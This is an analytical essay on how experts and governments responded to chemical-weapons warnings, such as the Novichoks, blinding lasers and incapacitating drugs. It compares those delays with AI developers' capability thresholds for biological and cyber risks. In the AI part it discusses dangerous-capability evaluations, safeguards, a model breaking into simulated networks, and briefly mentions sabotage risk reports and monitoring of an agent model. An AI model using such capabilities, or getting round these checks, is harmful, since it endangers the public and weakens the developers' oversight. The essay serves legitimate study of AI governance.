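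Board members could not have learned from papers on AI in chemistry how easily someone could misuse a company's private model, because nobody had tried it and published the result. The Spiez organisers found out by asking people who had such a model. Asking took little effort, and the company answered with an experiment that took less than a day of computing. This approach works only with developers who are willing to look for ways their own products could be misused and report what they find.

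### How little a short record can prove

Five kinds of danger have arrived since the 2012 report:

- the use of an unlisted industrial chemical as a weapon, in Syria;
- an armed group making its own chemical weapons;
- riot control agents on a modern battlefield;
- attacks with Novichoks;
- the poisoning of individuals with tiny amounts of other agents.

The sarin attack in Syria is not on the list because the government already had a stockpile and the attack involved no new route to a weapon. A generous scorer would credit the board with the first three, because it had said that investigators might face an attack with no listed chemical, that armed groups were a growing concern, and that munitions for riot control agents were on sale. It missed the other two because it had failed to warn governments that the Novichoks were a real threat, and its chapter on delivery did not discuss assassins.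 That makes three hits in five, or 60%.

This figure means very little. Suppose the board has some underlying chance, *p*, of foreseeing any given danger. If the dangers are independent of one another, the probability of exactly *k* hits in *n* dangers is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing which *k* dangers the board foresaw. For three hits in five, there are ten ways.

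Three hits in five are compatible with a true hit rate, *p*, of anywhere from about 15% to about 95%, so the board could be bad at forecasting or excellent. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* only when a result at least this extreme in one direction would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The chance of three or more hits is about 2.7% if *p* is 15%, and the chance of three or fewer is about 2.3% if *p* is 95%, both close to that threshold.

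A longer record would narrow the range. With 60 hits in 100 dangers, the range would be about 50% to 70%. But five dangers emerged in 14 years, and at that rate 100 would take 280 years.

The true uncertainty is wider still, because the dangers were not independent and the scoring is debatable. The first two dangers came out of the same wars in Syria and Iraq. A stricter scorer might give the board no credit for worrying about armed groups in 2012, 17 years after a Japanese cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, and might reject the riot control warning because it described much larger munitions. That would leave one hit in five, which is consistent with any true rate from about 1% to 72%.

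A few cases can still show how a process fails, even if they are too few to show how often. The board missed Novichok because of secrecy, and it missed the assassinations because of an assumption about scale. Both weaknesses would be worth fixing whatever the board's true hit rate was.

### Vague wording, hindsight and prevented dangers

Much of what the board wrote could not be proved wrong. In 2012, it judged that nanotechnology was unlikely to make existing agents dramatically more useful to an army, "but it could be exploited in the development of new agents". The board could claim to have been right whether or not a nanotechnology weapon ever appeared.

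Words such as "low" and "unlikely" also mean different things to different people. In 1951, American intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. As he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

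The board's reports would have been easier to score if they had included probabilities. If the board had defined "low" as a 5% chance of a weapon within five years, about one in twenty of the risks it called low should have led to a weapon in that time, and governments could have begun to check whether it was underestimating or overestimating the danger. Calling a risk low already implies a rough estimate. Scientists may reasonably object that they can't calculate such a figure, but they could give a range, such as 1% to 10%, to show what they mean.

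The board could be precise when the subject allowed it. In 2023, it wrote that the destruction of declared chemical stockpiles was on track to finish that year, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July. Anyone could check this forecast, though it was much easier to make than a prediction about a new weapon because it concerned an industrial schedule that inspectors were watching closely.

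Hindsight also distorts the scoring. The 2018 report's sentence on AI is easy to find and admire for someone who knows about the drug-discovery demonstration, but governments had much less reason to pick it out at the time. The board put AI in one recommendation with computational chemistry, big data, forensic science, remote sensing and unmanned systems, and elsewhere it asked the OPCW to keep watching biotechnology, nanotechnology and 3D printing. With a list that long, one of the fields was almost bound to produce something alarming. The warning about AI was correct, but it did little to help anyone choose what to work on first.

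Scorers need to check dates carefully for the same reason. The board's warning that unlisted chemicals could take the OPCW by surprise appears in a report dated 30 April 2018, eight weeks after the Salisbury attack, so it cannot count as a forecast of the attack, even if the board drafted the passage earlier. To avoid such mistakes, a scorer could extract the claims and have other people grade them without knowing who made them or when. Outsiders would also need to see the evidence behind each claim. This is harder now because the board removed all references from the public version of its 2023 report and offered the full version only to governments that asked.

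A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, if people act on it and prevent the danger. This is possible for a board whose purpose is prevention, but it is also a convenient excuse, so anyone who makes the argument should be able to say who acted and what they did. That is difficult for sprayers, because the board was still calling for monitoring and codes of conduct in 2023, while the devices became cheaper and more common. Attackers probably had reasons unrelated to the warning for not using them.

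Other warnings don't prevent an attack but are still useful, as the board's 2018 advice on unlisted agents probably was in the Navalny case. A score based only on whether the danger arrived doesn't measure this usefulness.

### Larger tests of foresight

Researchers in other fields have tested larger sets of forecasts. In *Long-term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory collected forecasts that several authors had published in the 1990s about the technology armies would have by 2020, and asked experts to judge the accuracy of each from open sources. Overall accuracy was quite high by several measures, but it differed sharply between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects.

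This is encouraging for anyone who has to look decades ahead. But most of those forecasts concerned things that armies wanted and were paying to develop, so the forecasters could follow budgets and research programmes. The chemical board has to predict what people might do in secret, against the wishes of most governments. Accuracy also differed so much between the two kinds of technology that a good record in that field does not carry over to chemical weapons or to forecasts of AI progress. The two researchers also worked for an institution that uses long-range forecasts to plan its spending, so they had some interest in finding them useful.

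Conservation offers a closer parallel to the board's work. In 2009, William Sutherland and colleagues ran the first global horizon scan of threats and opportunities for wildlife. Experts proposed little-known issues, scored them, discussed them and scored them again until they had a list of 15. A decade later, in *Ten Years On* (2019), the group checked what had become of each:

| Result after ten years | Issues |
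|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Minor effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five with widespread effects included microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Altogether, 12 of the 15 issues (80%) had emerged, and only three could count as false alarms. Even with 15 cases, the same calculation as before gives a wide range, from about 52% to 96%.

The scanners chose issues that seemed likely to matter, so they had no dismissals to score. The 15 results also didn't show what the scan had left out. A scan can have very few false alarms and still miss the most important development of the decade. Checking for such misses would require a separate list of what turned out to be important, ideally compiled by people who had not seen the original scan. The group also assessed its own scan, although it surveyed 12 conservation organisations too and found that most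 of the issues had become better known to them.

The conservation review was still more systematic than anything the chemical board has published about its own forecasts. The board began reviewing them in 2018, when it opened several chapters with a short account of what it had said in 2012. In doing so, it admitted that it had expected too much of biological production, but it mostly repeated its earlier views without assessing their accuracy. In 2023, it dropped these sections, though it still compared a few technologies, such as 3D printing, with their state five years earlier.

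## How long warnings took to become decisions

The Novichok listing took effect more than nine years after the board first discussed the agents, partly because evidence was scarce. In three other cases, experts had most of the evidence they needed, so it is easier to see how governments responded to their advice. Governments banned blinding laser weapons before armies had widely deployed them, but restricted the use of incapacitating drugs 19 years after the Moscow theatre siege. They also spent almost two decades discussing which factories to declare, although the board had answered that question in 1999.

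### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and a strong enough beam can permanently blind a person. American military magazines were covering laser weapons by the mid-1980s. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, held four expert meetings on them between 1989 and 1991. The first, in June 1989, brought together weapons specialists, eye doctors, lawyers and psychologists who had studied the effects of blindness. The second, a year later, focused on what lasers do to the eye.

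Governments already had a suitable treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which lets them add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. Delegates to its first review conference, in Vienna, adopted a protocol on blinding lasers on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, 1996). The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and came into force on 30 July 1998. According to an ICRC press release reproduced in *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (Acronym Institute, 1998), this was the first time governments had outlawed a weapon before it reached the battlefield since they banned exploding bullets in 1868.

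The ban was fairly easy to agree partly because armies gave up little. During the talks, the news agency IPS reported that the draft did not cover blinding as an incidental effect of legitimate laser use, and the final text kept this exception. Armies could therefore keep their rangefinders and targeting lasers and still aim lasers at an enemy's optical equipment. The protocol also leaves governments free to develop and stockpile the banned weapons. It does not require them to disclose their stocks and provides for no inspections or sanctions, according to FAS, an American scientists' organisation. Blinding lasers were also not yet in wide service, so few officers had built plans or careers around them.

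This explanation fits the United States less well. The US government had allowed laser weapons on the battlefield for 22 years before it joined 43 other countries in approving the ban. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, calls the change a "stunning reversal" and attributes it to intervention at the highest levels of the Clinton administration. If senior officials had to step in, others in the government probably thought the weapons were worth keeping.

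Armies also had something to gain from a ban, because a country with expensively trained pilots could lose more from the spread of blinding lasers than it gained from owning them. IPS reported fears that the weapons would spread to separatist and terrorist groups. It cited a Human Rights Watch claim that the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack had planned to use a vehicle-mounted laser against a police building.

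### Incapacitating drugs after the Moscow siege

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use riot control agents, which it defines as chemicals not listed in its schedules whose irritating or disabling effects soon wear off. It does not make clear whether police may use anything stronger. In October 2002, Russian forces used an aerosol of stronger drugs, which act on the brain, to end a siege in Moscow. The drugs killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*.

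The board discussed such drugs in April 2011, and its chair explained to governments in March 2013 that the main difficulty is controlling the dose. In a hospital, an anaesthetist chooses a dose for one patient and can adjust it. When security forces spray the same drug into a building, people in some parts of the building breathe in far more than others. Age and health also affect how people respond, so a dose that sedates one person can kill another. Security forces need the drug to work quickly, which pushes the dose up. A drug that is safe in medicine can therefore be very dangerous as an aerosol, and the board objected to calling such chemicals "non-lethal".

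In its 2012 report to the OPCW, the board called its technical discussion of the subject "exhaustive" and advised inspectors to prepare for an investigation. In 2018, it reported that the discussions "remain exhausted" and that there was no value in reopening them, because the scientific facts had not changed. The board considered the remaining question one of policy, and governments had to decide whether the treaty allowed this kind of policing.

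The decision took another three and a half years. Australia, the United States and Switzerland initiated it, and it followed "years of work", according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021). The Executive Council recommended a text in March 2021, and the Conference voted on it on 1 December. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe voted against. Syria, which had lost its voting rights that April, joined China, Iran and Russia in a statement on the proposal.

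The sponsors won 85 of the 95 votes cast, well above the required two-thirds majority, which excludes abstentions. If abstentions had counted, the sponsors would have needed 86 votes and fallen one short.

The decision is narrow. Under the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), releasing these drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Munitions and devices specifically designed to harm people by releasing the drugs count as chemical weapons. The decision does not address other permitted uses, such as medicine. Members added nothing to the Schedules, so governments have no new chemicals to declare. In its 2023 report to the OPCW, the board also identified a gap in the wording. "Aerosolised" refers to fine particles and droplets, so members would have to revise the text to cover gases and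 vapours.

Governments disagree about how much the decision binds them. South Korea was one of its 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021) but told the Conference that the decision created no obligations and only recorded a common understanding (quoted in Quinn's meeting summary, *OPCW*, 2021). France voted in favour but encouraged further exchanges (*Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic to the OPCW*, 2021).

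Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, said that the decision conflicted with the treaty and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He estimated that about 10,000 such substances exist, with uses including farming and medicine, the Russian news agency TASS reported. A list would have made the rule clearer, but also easier to evade. The decision covers only aerosols used for law enforcement, so it does not threaten farmers or drug companies.

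Neither the siege nor the board's advice seems to have prompted the vote directly. The US State Department said the United States led the effort behind the decision, partly because of concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. This is one side's account, but it would explain why the sponsors forced a vote they knew Russia and Iran would oppose.

Members also asked the board to keep reviewing the science and to report on it at least at every review conference. In 2023, the board recommended that the Director-General consider a new working group on the subject, which it had seen no value in reopening five years earlier. It said it was watching rapid changes in the drug and chemical industries, including their use of AI. In his published reply, the Director-General agreed that the board should remain vigilant, but his comments on these drugs did not mention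 a working group. The board was still asking governments for technical data on the drugs more than ten years after it had advised inspectors to start preparing.

### The meaning of "produced by synthesis"

A dispute over the phrase "produced by synthesis" has lasted even longer. Governments must declare factories that make more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year, with a lower limit for some chemicals, but the rule covers only chemicals made by synthesis. The dispute is over whether that includes biological processes, such as yeast making alcohol in a brewery or modified bacteria, which can make industrial chemicals. If it does, governments have to declare the plants that use these processes, and inspectors may be able to visit them.

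In December 1997, members decided that biological processes count when a factory makes listed chemicals. They left the question open for unlisted chemicals and referred it to the board in November 1998. The board answered in 1999 that synthesis includes biological production. Few plants were then making organic chemicals biologically in large enough quantities to declare, so the answer made little practical difference.

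By 2012, the board thought this had changed. It repeated its advice in broader terms, saying that any process designed to form a chemical substance should count. Its working group on verification upheld the advice in 2015, and the board repeated it in 2018.

Member states neither accepted nor rejected it. In the OPCW's *Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2016), the Secretariat described the issue as "pending for more than 10 years" and asked governments how many more plants they would have to declare. *Results of the Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2017) gives answers from 32 countries, about one in six members. Twelve said they already declared plants whatever process the plants used, although four made exceptions, such as for alcoholic drinks. Another 17 said they did not, and three did not answer the question. One country could therefore declare a type of plant that another left out.

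The survey also suggested that the board's definition would add about 3,150 sites in the countries that supplied figures, of which 2,904 made food or drink. Exempting food, drink and biofuels would reduce the number to about 60. This looked like the basis for a compromise, and in 2018 the board suggested considering whether there were grounds to exempt some types of plant. Consultations were continuing that April, more than 19 years after members had referred the question to the board. In 2023, the board left the phrase out of its recommendations and asked the OPCW only to keep investigating how biotechnology might affect verification.

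The delay may have done little harm, because biological production of bulk chemicals grew more slowly than the board had expected. Many of the extra sites would also have been of little interest to inspectors because they made only one product. The Secretariat considers multipurpose batch plants more relevant, since their owners can more easily switch to other chemicals. But inspectors have no routine way to find out whether any of the roughly 60 remaining sites are relevant.

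### How the delays compare

The starting dates in this table are when the experts first met on the subject or gave their advice.

| | Blinding lasers | Incapacitating drugs | "Produced by synthesis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' warning or advice | June 1989 | April 2011 | 1999 |
| Decision | October 1995 | December 2021 | None by April 2018 |
| Time to decision | 6 years 4 months | 10 years 8 months | About 19 years without one |
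| Who had to agree | Every state at the review conference, then 20 states to bring the ban into force | Two-thirds of the states voting | Member states, in practice by consensus |
| What set off the decision | A scheduled review conference and a change in US policy | Concern about Iran and Russia, according to the United States | Nothing so far |

After agreeing to the laser ban, governments needed almost three more years to bring it into force. Its full response lag was therefore just over nine years, about the same as for the Novichoks. The decision on incapacitating drugs needed no ratification, so its lag was less than two years longer than the laser ban's. The laser ban stood out because it came before armies had widely fielded the weapon, so a nine-year response was fast enough, though a similar lag was too slow for the Novichoks.

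These figures depend on where the count begins. The Moscow siege of October 2002 was itself a warning, and counting from then makes the lag for incapacitating drugs 19 years. The laser count could also start with the magazine articles of the mid-1980s. With so few cases, the similar totals may be a coincidence, but every completed response took at least nine years.

### Why governments took so long

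Scientific uncertainty explains little of the delay in these three cases. The board finished its technical discussion of incapacitating drugs nine years before the vote, and it answered the question about synthesis before most of the plants concerned existed. The ICRC's experts held their last meeting in 1991, four years before the laser ban. Uncertainty explains more of the delay over the Novichoks, but even there most governments asked for better evidence only after an attack.

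Consensus rules are a more plausible cause because they let one government block everyone else, but the laser protocol passed under such a rule. The same Vienna conference was supposed to strengthen the rules on landmines, but according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI, it completed only the laser protocol. Both required consensus, but many armies already owned and relied on landmines. Delegates did not agree on stricter landmine rules until May 1996, and governments that wanted a complete ban negotiated one in a separate forum the following year.

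Members of the chemical treaty, unlike negotiators on the biological one, could have voted on incapacitating drugs years earlier, but they had a strong habit of avoiding votes. Several states opposed letting the OPCW say who was responsible for chemical attacks, so in June 2018 the members put the measure to a vote and passed it. CBW Events reports that this did political damage. The vote also gave the sponsors of the 2021 decision a recent example of winning a contested vote.

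Voting has drawbacks. Several countries abstained in 2021 because there was no consensus, according to Quinn, and Pakistan's ambassador warned that deciding without it led to politicisation. In November 2025, a senior Chinese diplomat complained that members increasingly called for votes and talked to one another less, as CGTN (2025) reported. The 2023 review conference had already ended without agreement on a substantive outcome, according to CBW Events' *The closing of the Fifth Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). A decision can also pass without the support of the governments whose behaviour matters most. Russia and Iran, the two countries that worried the American sponsors of the decision on incapacitating drugs, opposed it, so it may not restrain them.

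How much powerful states had to give up fits the evidence better. Armies gave up little under the laser ban, but stricter rules on landmines required much more of them. Russia had already used incapacitating drugs and might want to use them again. Its ambassador in Washington said that the United States and its allies had promoted limits on these drugs for several years and that Russia "categorically" opposed them, according to TASS. Russia's opposition probably helps explain why the sponsors spent years seeking agreement before calling a vote.

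But cost cannot explain why members did not settle the dispute over synthesis, since a settlement with the exemptions would have added only about 60 plants in the countries surveyed. Even when a change would cost little, someone needs a reason to spend time on it. Every case that ended in a decision had determined sponsors. The ICRC campaigned on lasers, three governments initiated the decision on incapacitating drugs, and three of Britain's allies proposed listing Novichoks after the Salisbury attack. The board kept repeating its advice on synthesis, but it could not act as a sponsor.

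Even a disaster does not guarantee that a government will sponsor a proposal. The Salisbury poisoning led to a formal proposal within eight months, while the deaths in Moscow led to no decision for 19 years. The British government had a strong reason to raise the Salisbury poisoning because it was the victim of the attack. The Russian government knew the most about what had happened in Moscow, but it had used the drugs itself and could say that it had been rescuing hostages. Other governments may have been reluctant to condemn a rescue attempt.

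The remaining explanation is that members had not agreed in advance what would require them to decide. None of these cases had such a trigger, so they cannot show directly whether one would have helped. In the dispute over synthesis, for example, members could have agreed in 1999 to settle the definition once the board reported that biological production on a declarable scale was no longer rare. The board reported such a change in 2012, and members would then have had to decide instead of continuing their consultations.

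A scheduled meeting is a weaker trigger. The Vienna conference gave supporters of the laser ban a date to work towards, but the chemical treaty's members held four review conferences between 2003 and 2018 without settling either dispute. The 2021 decision on incapacitating drugs has the same weakness, because it requires the board to report at every review conference but does not require members to respond. The treaty's procedure for changing the Schedules is stronger, because a change recommended by the Council goes ahead if members do nothing.

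Governments that dislike a decision would probably resist the trigger for it too. They might resist less while the burden was still distant, as it was for most armies when they accepted the laser ban. A trigger can also be badly designed. If the board's definition of synthesis had taken effect automatically and in full, governments would have had to declare thousands of plants that make food and drink. To avoid this, members would have needed to agree on the exemptions when they agreed on the trigger.

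## Choosing capability thresholds for AI models

Members of the chemical treaty let their disputes run for years partly because they had never agreed what finding would require them to make a decision. A developer that sets a capability threshold specifies such a finding before the evidence arrives. The developer has to word the threshold so that testers can tell when a model has crossed it, although no such model may exist yet.

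### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and was still in use in August 2026, when the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restated the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. A post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes the lower ones. The Google DeepMind thresholds below use the September 2025 wording. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

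| Framework | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. CB-2: "functionally substitute" for the rare experts needed to develop new ones | No threshold in the policy's table |
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people | High: removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
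| Google DeepMind | Helping actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause harm on that scale |
| EU code | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve | The same two tests, applied to large-scale, sophisticated attacks |

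OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development too. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections on models that reach either of its levels. These include filters that screen conversations in real time and security against theft of the model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company no longer commits to everything it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become much more likely, but it does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do.

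The EU code sets no threshold itself but requires developers who sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. The code covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, has the same four categories.

All these definitions leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices (100 in a million) or all of them.

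The definitions are better on what to compare a model with. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, small improvements add up. If testers compared each model only with its predecessor, and each was 10% more helpful than the last, they might never see a reason for alarm, although eight such steps would more than double the help available.

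### What to do when the tests are inconclusive

In 2012 the chemical treaty's science board said that it had too little published evidence to assess the Novichoks, and governments in effect took this as a reason to leave the Schedules unchanged. Anthropic has instead treated missing evidence as a reason to act. In May 2025, its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 described a range of biological tests, including trials with people and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that its ASL-3 safeguards are meant to prevent, so it released the model with those safeguards on.

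Anthropic has kept to this approach at the lower threshold. In its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, the company conceded that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model has passed CB-1 (Anthropic, 2026). It still treats its recent models as if they had, including the small, inexpensive Haiku 5.5.

The higher threshold is more difficult, because Anthropic has repeatedly judged that its models fall short of it. In June 2026, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model above CB-1 and below CB-2. Experts had found that it struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific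 errors that users outside the field did not notice. Anthropic still gave it the expanded biology safeguards it had introduced for its most capable models, and gave narrower ones to the weaker Sonnet 5.5, released the same month.

Anthropic therefore seems to be using a level between CB-1 and CB-2 that it has never written down. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that intermediate warning levels would correct a bias towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. CB-2 shows this bias because it describes the complete development of a new weapon. No responsible tester will carry that out, but testers can conclude that the model falls short if they find a weakness at any stage. A written intermediate level could be based on something testers can observe, such as how much the model speeds up an expert team's work. Anthropic accepts this idea for automated research,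 where its policy suggests that it might add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

The need for such a level was clearer by November 2026, when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Skilled participants had 16 hours for difficult research tasks with the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days in the Opus 5.5 trial. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these results, agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

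OpenAI has applied the same principle to cyberattacks. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development, and it announced this the next day. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training. Later evidence suggests that the concern was justified. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, started with some extra access and faced no active defenders, but the institute said that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

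"Cannot rule out" still needs a number, because nobody can ever rule a danger out completely. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the loss from leaving a dangerous model without them. Applying the safeguards is the better bet when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the loss would be 99 times the cost, a developer should act at any probability above 1%. If it would be only four times the cost, the developer can wait until the probability passes 20%. Nobody can measure the loss from a pandemic-scale weapon precisely, but with even a rough ratio, outsiders could see how cautious a developer intends to be, and it would be harder to demand more certainty when a launch is near.

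### What a laboratory trial can settle

The most direct evidence for the thresholds about novices comes from uplift trials, in which researchers randomly choose who gets AI. Hong and colleagues ran one with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

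This was reassuring about the models of that time, but it was also a reason not to rely too much on written tests. The same generation of models had done very well on those tests, and a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may not be able to guide a beginner through it.

But the trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. AI might have cut the completion rate by nearly four-fifths or almost tripled it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI improved success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

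The result also cannot rule out dangerous capabilities in later models. Newer models may give the help that the tested ones could not, and people get better at using AI. Because the participants were novices, the trial provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams.

A positive result would have stayed relevant for longer, because if mid-2025 models had helped novices a great deal, developers could reasonably have assumed that stronger models would too. A framework could therefore require safeguards on all later models of similar or greater ability if a trial finds substantial uplift, but allow developers to relax them only for the tested models if it finds none.

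Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 used a current model and skilled people, but part of its evidence was the participants' opinion. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. People may be poor judges of how they would have managed without a tool, and a comparison group working without the model would give better evidence. Such exercises also take a lot of expert time. This is a difficulty for Anthropic because, according to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on tests run with people.

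### Combining a broad rule with specific tests

The chemical treaty's broad ban covered the poison used on Alexei Navalny even though the Schedules did not. AI developers also need a broad rule alongside their specific tests, because models soon outgrow any fixed list of tests. A test can no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones once every new model gets the top score. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had done so on many of Anthropic's concrete tests, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card.

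A single test can also raise a false alarm. Haiku 5.5 outscored Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one biology test, so a threshold tied to that score would have singled it out, even though Anthropic rated it less able than either to help develop new weapons.

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy specified tests in advance. The company dropped this approach because it decided that preset tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". It began to require an argument, based on whatever evidence was available, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It has since stopped listing the safeguards that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid".

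This solved one problem, but a developer that commits to no particular result can look at its scores and decide that they fall just short of the threshold. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's method as gathering a lot of data, "and then we vibe", though he thinks most of the decisions turn out well. Anthropic (2026) said in February that ruling out that its model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it did not rely on those assessments alone and published a sabotage risk report in case the model had crossed it.

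Specific tests would be more useful for triggering reviews and safeguards than for determining whether a model is dangerous. That judgment would still rest on the broad definition, and developers could add new tests at any time. Before each round of testing, a developer would publish the scores that would lead to a full review or temporary safeguards. A developer that went ahead anyway after a model reached one of those scores would have to explain why. The Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention play a similar role alongside the treaty's broad ban.

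Broad rules need careful wording too. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks depends on automation, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. The EU code would cover this because it considers whether attacks have become easier or more harmful, with or without automation. Anthropic has a larger gap, since the table in its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. The company covers cyberattacks in a separate compliance document, tests for hacking ability and filters dangerous requests, but the policy does not specify what level of hacking ability would require stronger protection.

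### How American limits on computer speed went out of date

Numerical thresholds are easier to check than broad definitions, but they become outdated. During the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of fast computers to countries such as China and Russia because the machines could help design nuclear weapons and break codes. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS.

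Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart set out the reasoning for such a limit in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the US government. They argued that controls make sense only if important military work needs fast computers, countries of concern can do that work, and governments can actually control the machines.

If so, a useful limit lies between the speed of the fastest computers that nobody can control, because they are small, common or easy to buy elsewhere, and the speed that the military work requires. A limit below this range burdens exporters without stopping anyone, and one above it lets through computers that can do the military work. As ordinary computers improve, the bottom of the range rises and the limit has to rise with it. The limit no longer serves a purpose if computers that nobody can control become fast enough for the military work.

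Officials had already raised their limit from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. The study informed a new system the following year, with separate limits for different groups of countries. For civilian buyers in the group that included China and Russia, the limit rose as follows:

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
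| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about every 16 months on average, but it stayed the same for nearly four years, by which time personal computers were approaching the separate limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. Officials then raised it five times in two and a half years. Congress had slowed increases in 1997 by requiring the president to give 180 days' notice before raising the speed above which exporters had to notify the government of a sale. Buyers could also link several permitted machines together. In 2006 regulators replaced MTOPS with a measure better suited to newer processors.

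In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the study lacked evidence that computers below the proposed limits were uncontrollable. It also criticized the study for not assessing what countries of concern could do with the computers. The logic of the two speeds was sound, but the government had to estimate both, and exporters stood to gain from a high estimate of what was uncontrollable.

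The same logic applies to AI safeguards. Once anyone can get an ability from a freely downloadable model, a filter on one company's product cannot bring it back under control. Anthropic similarly argues for separating its own promises from its advice to the industry, because the overall risk depends on every developer. But a dangerous ability is still dangerous when it is common, and with the fixed baselines of 2021 and 2023, a developer can recognise that a model is dangerous and then ask separately how much its own safeguards can still achieve.

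Anthropic's first policy also required testers to leave a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods. The company removed this requirement in 2024 because the science of testing could not support such precise predictions. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer.

### Compute thresholds in AI law

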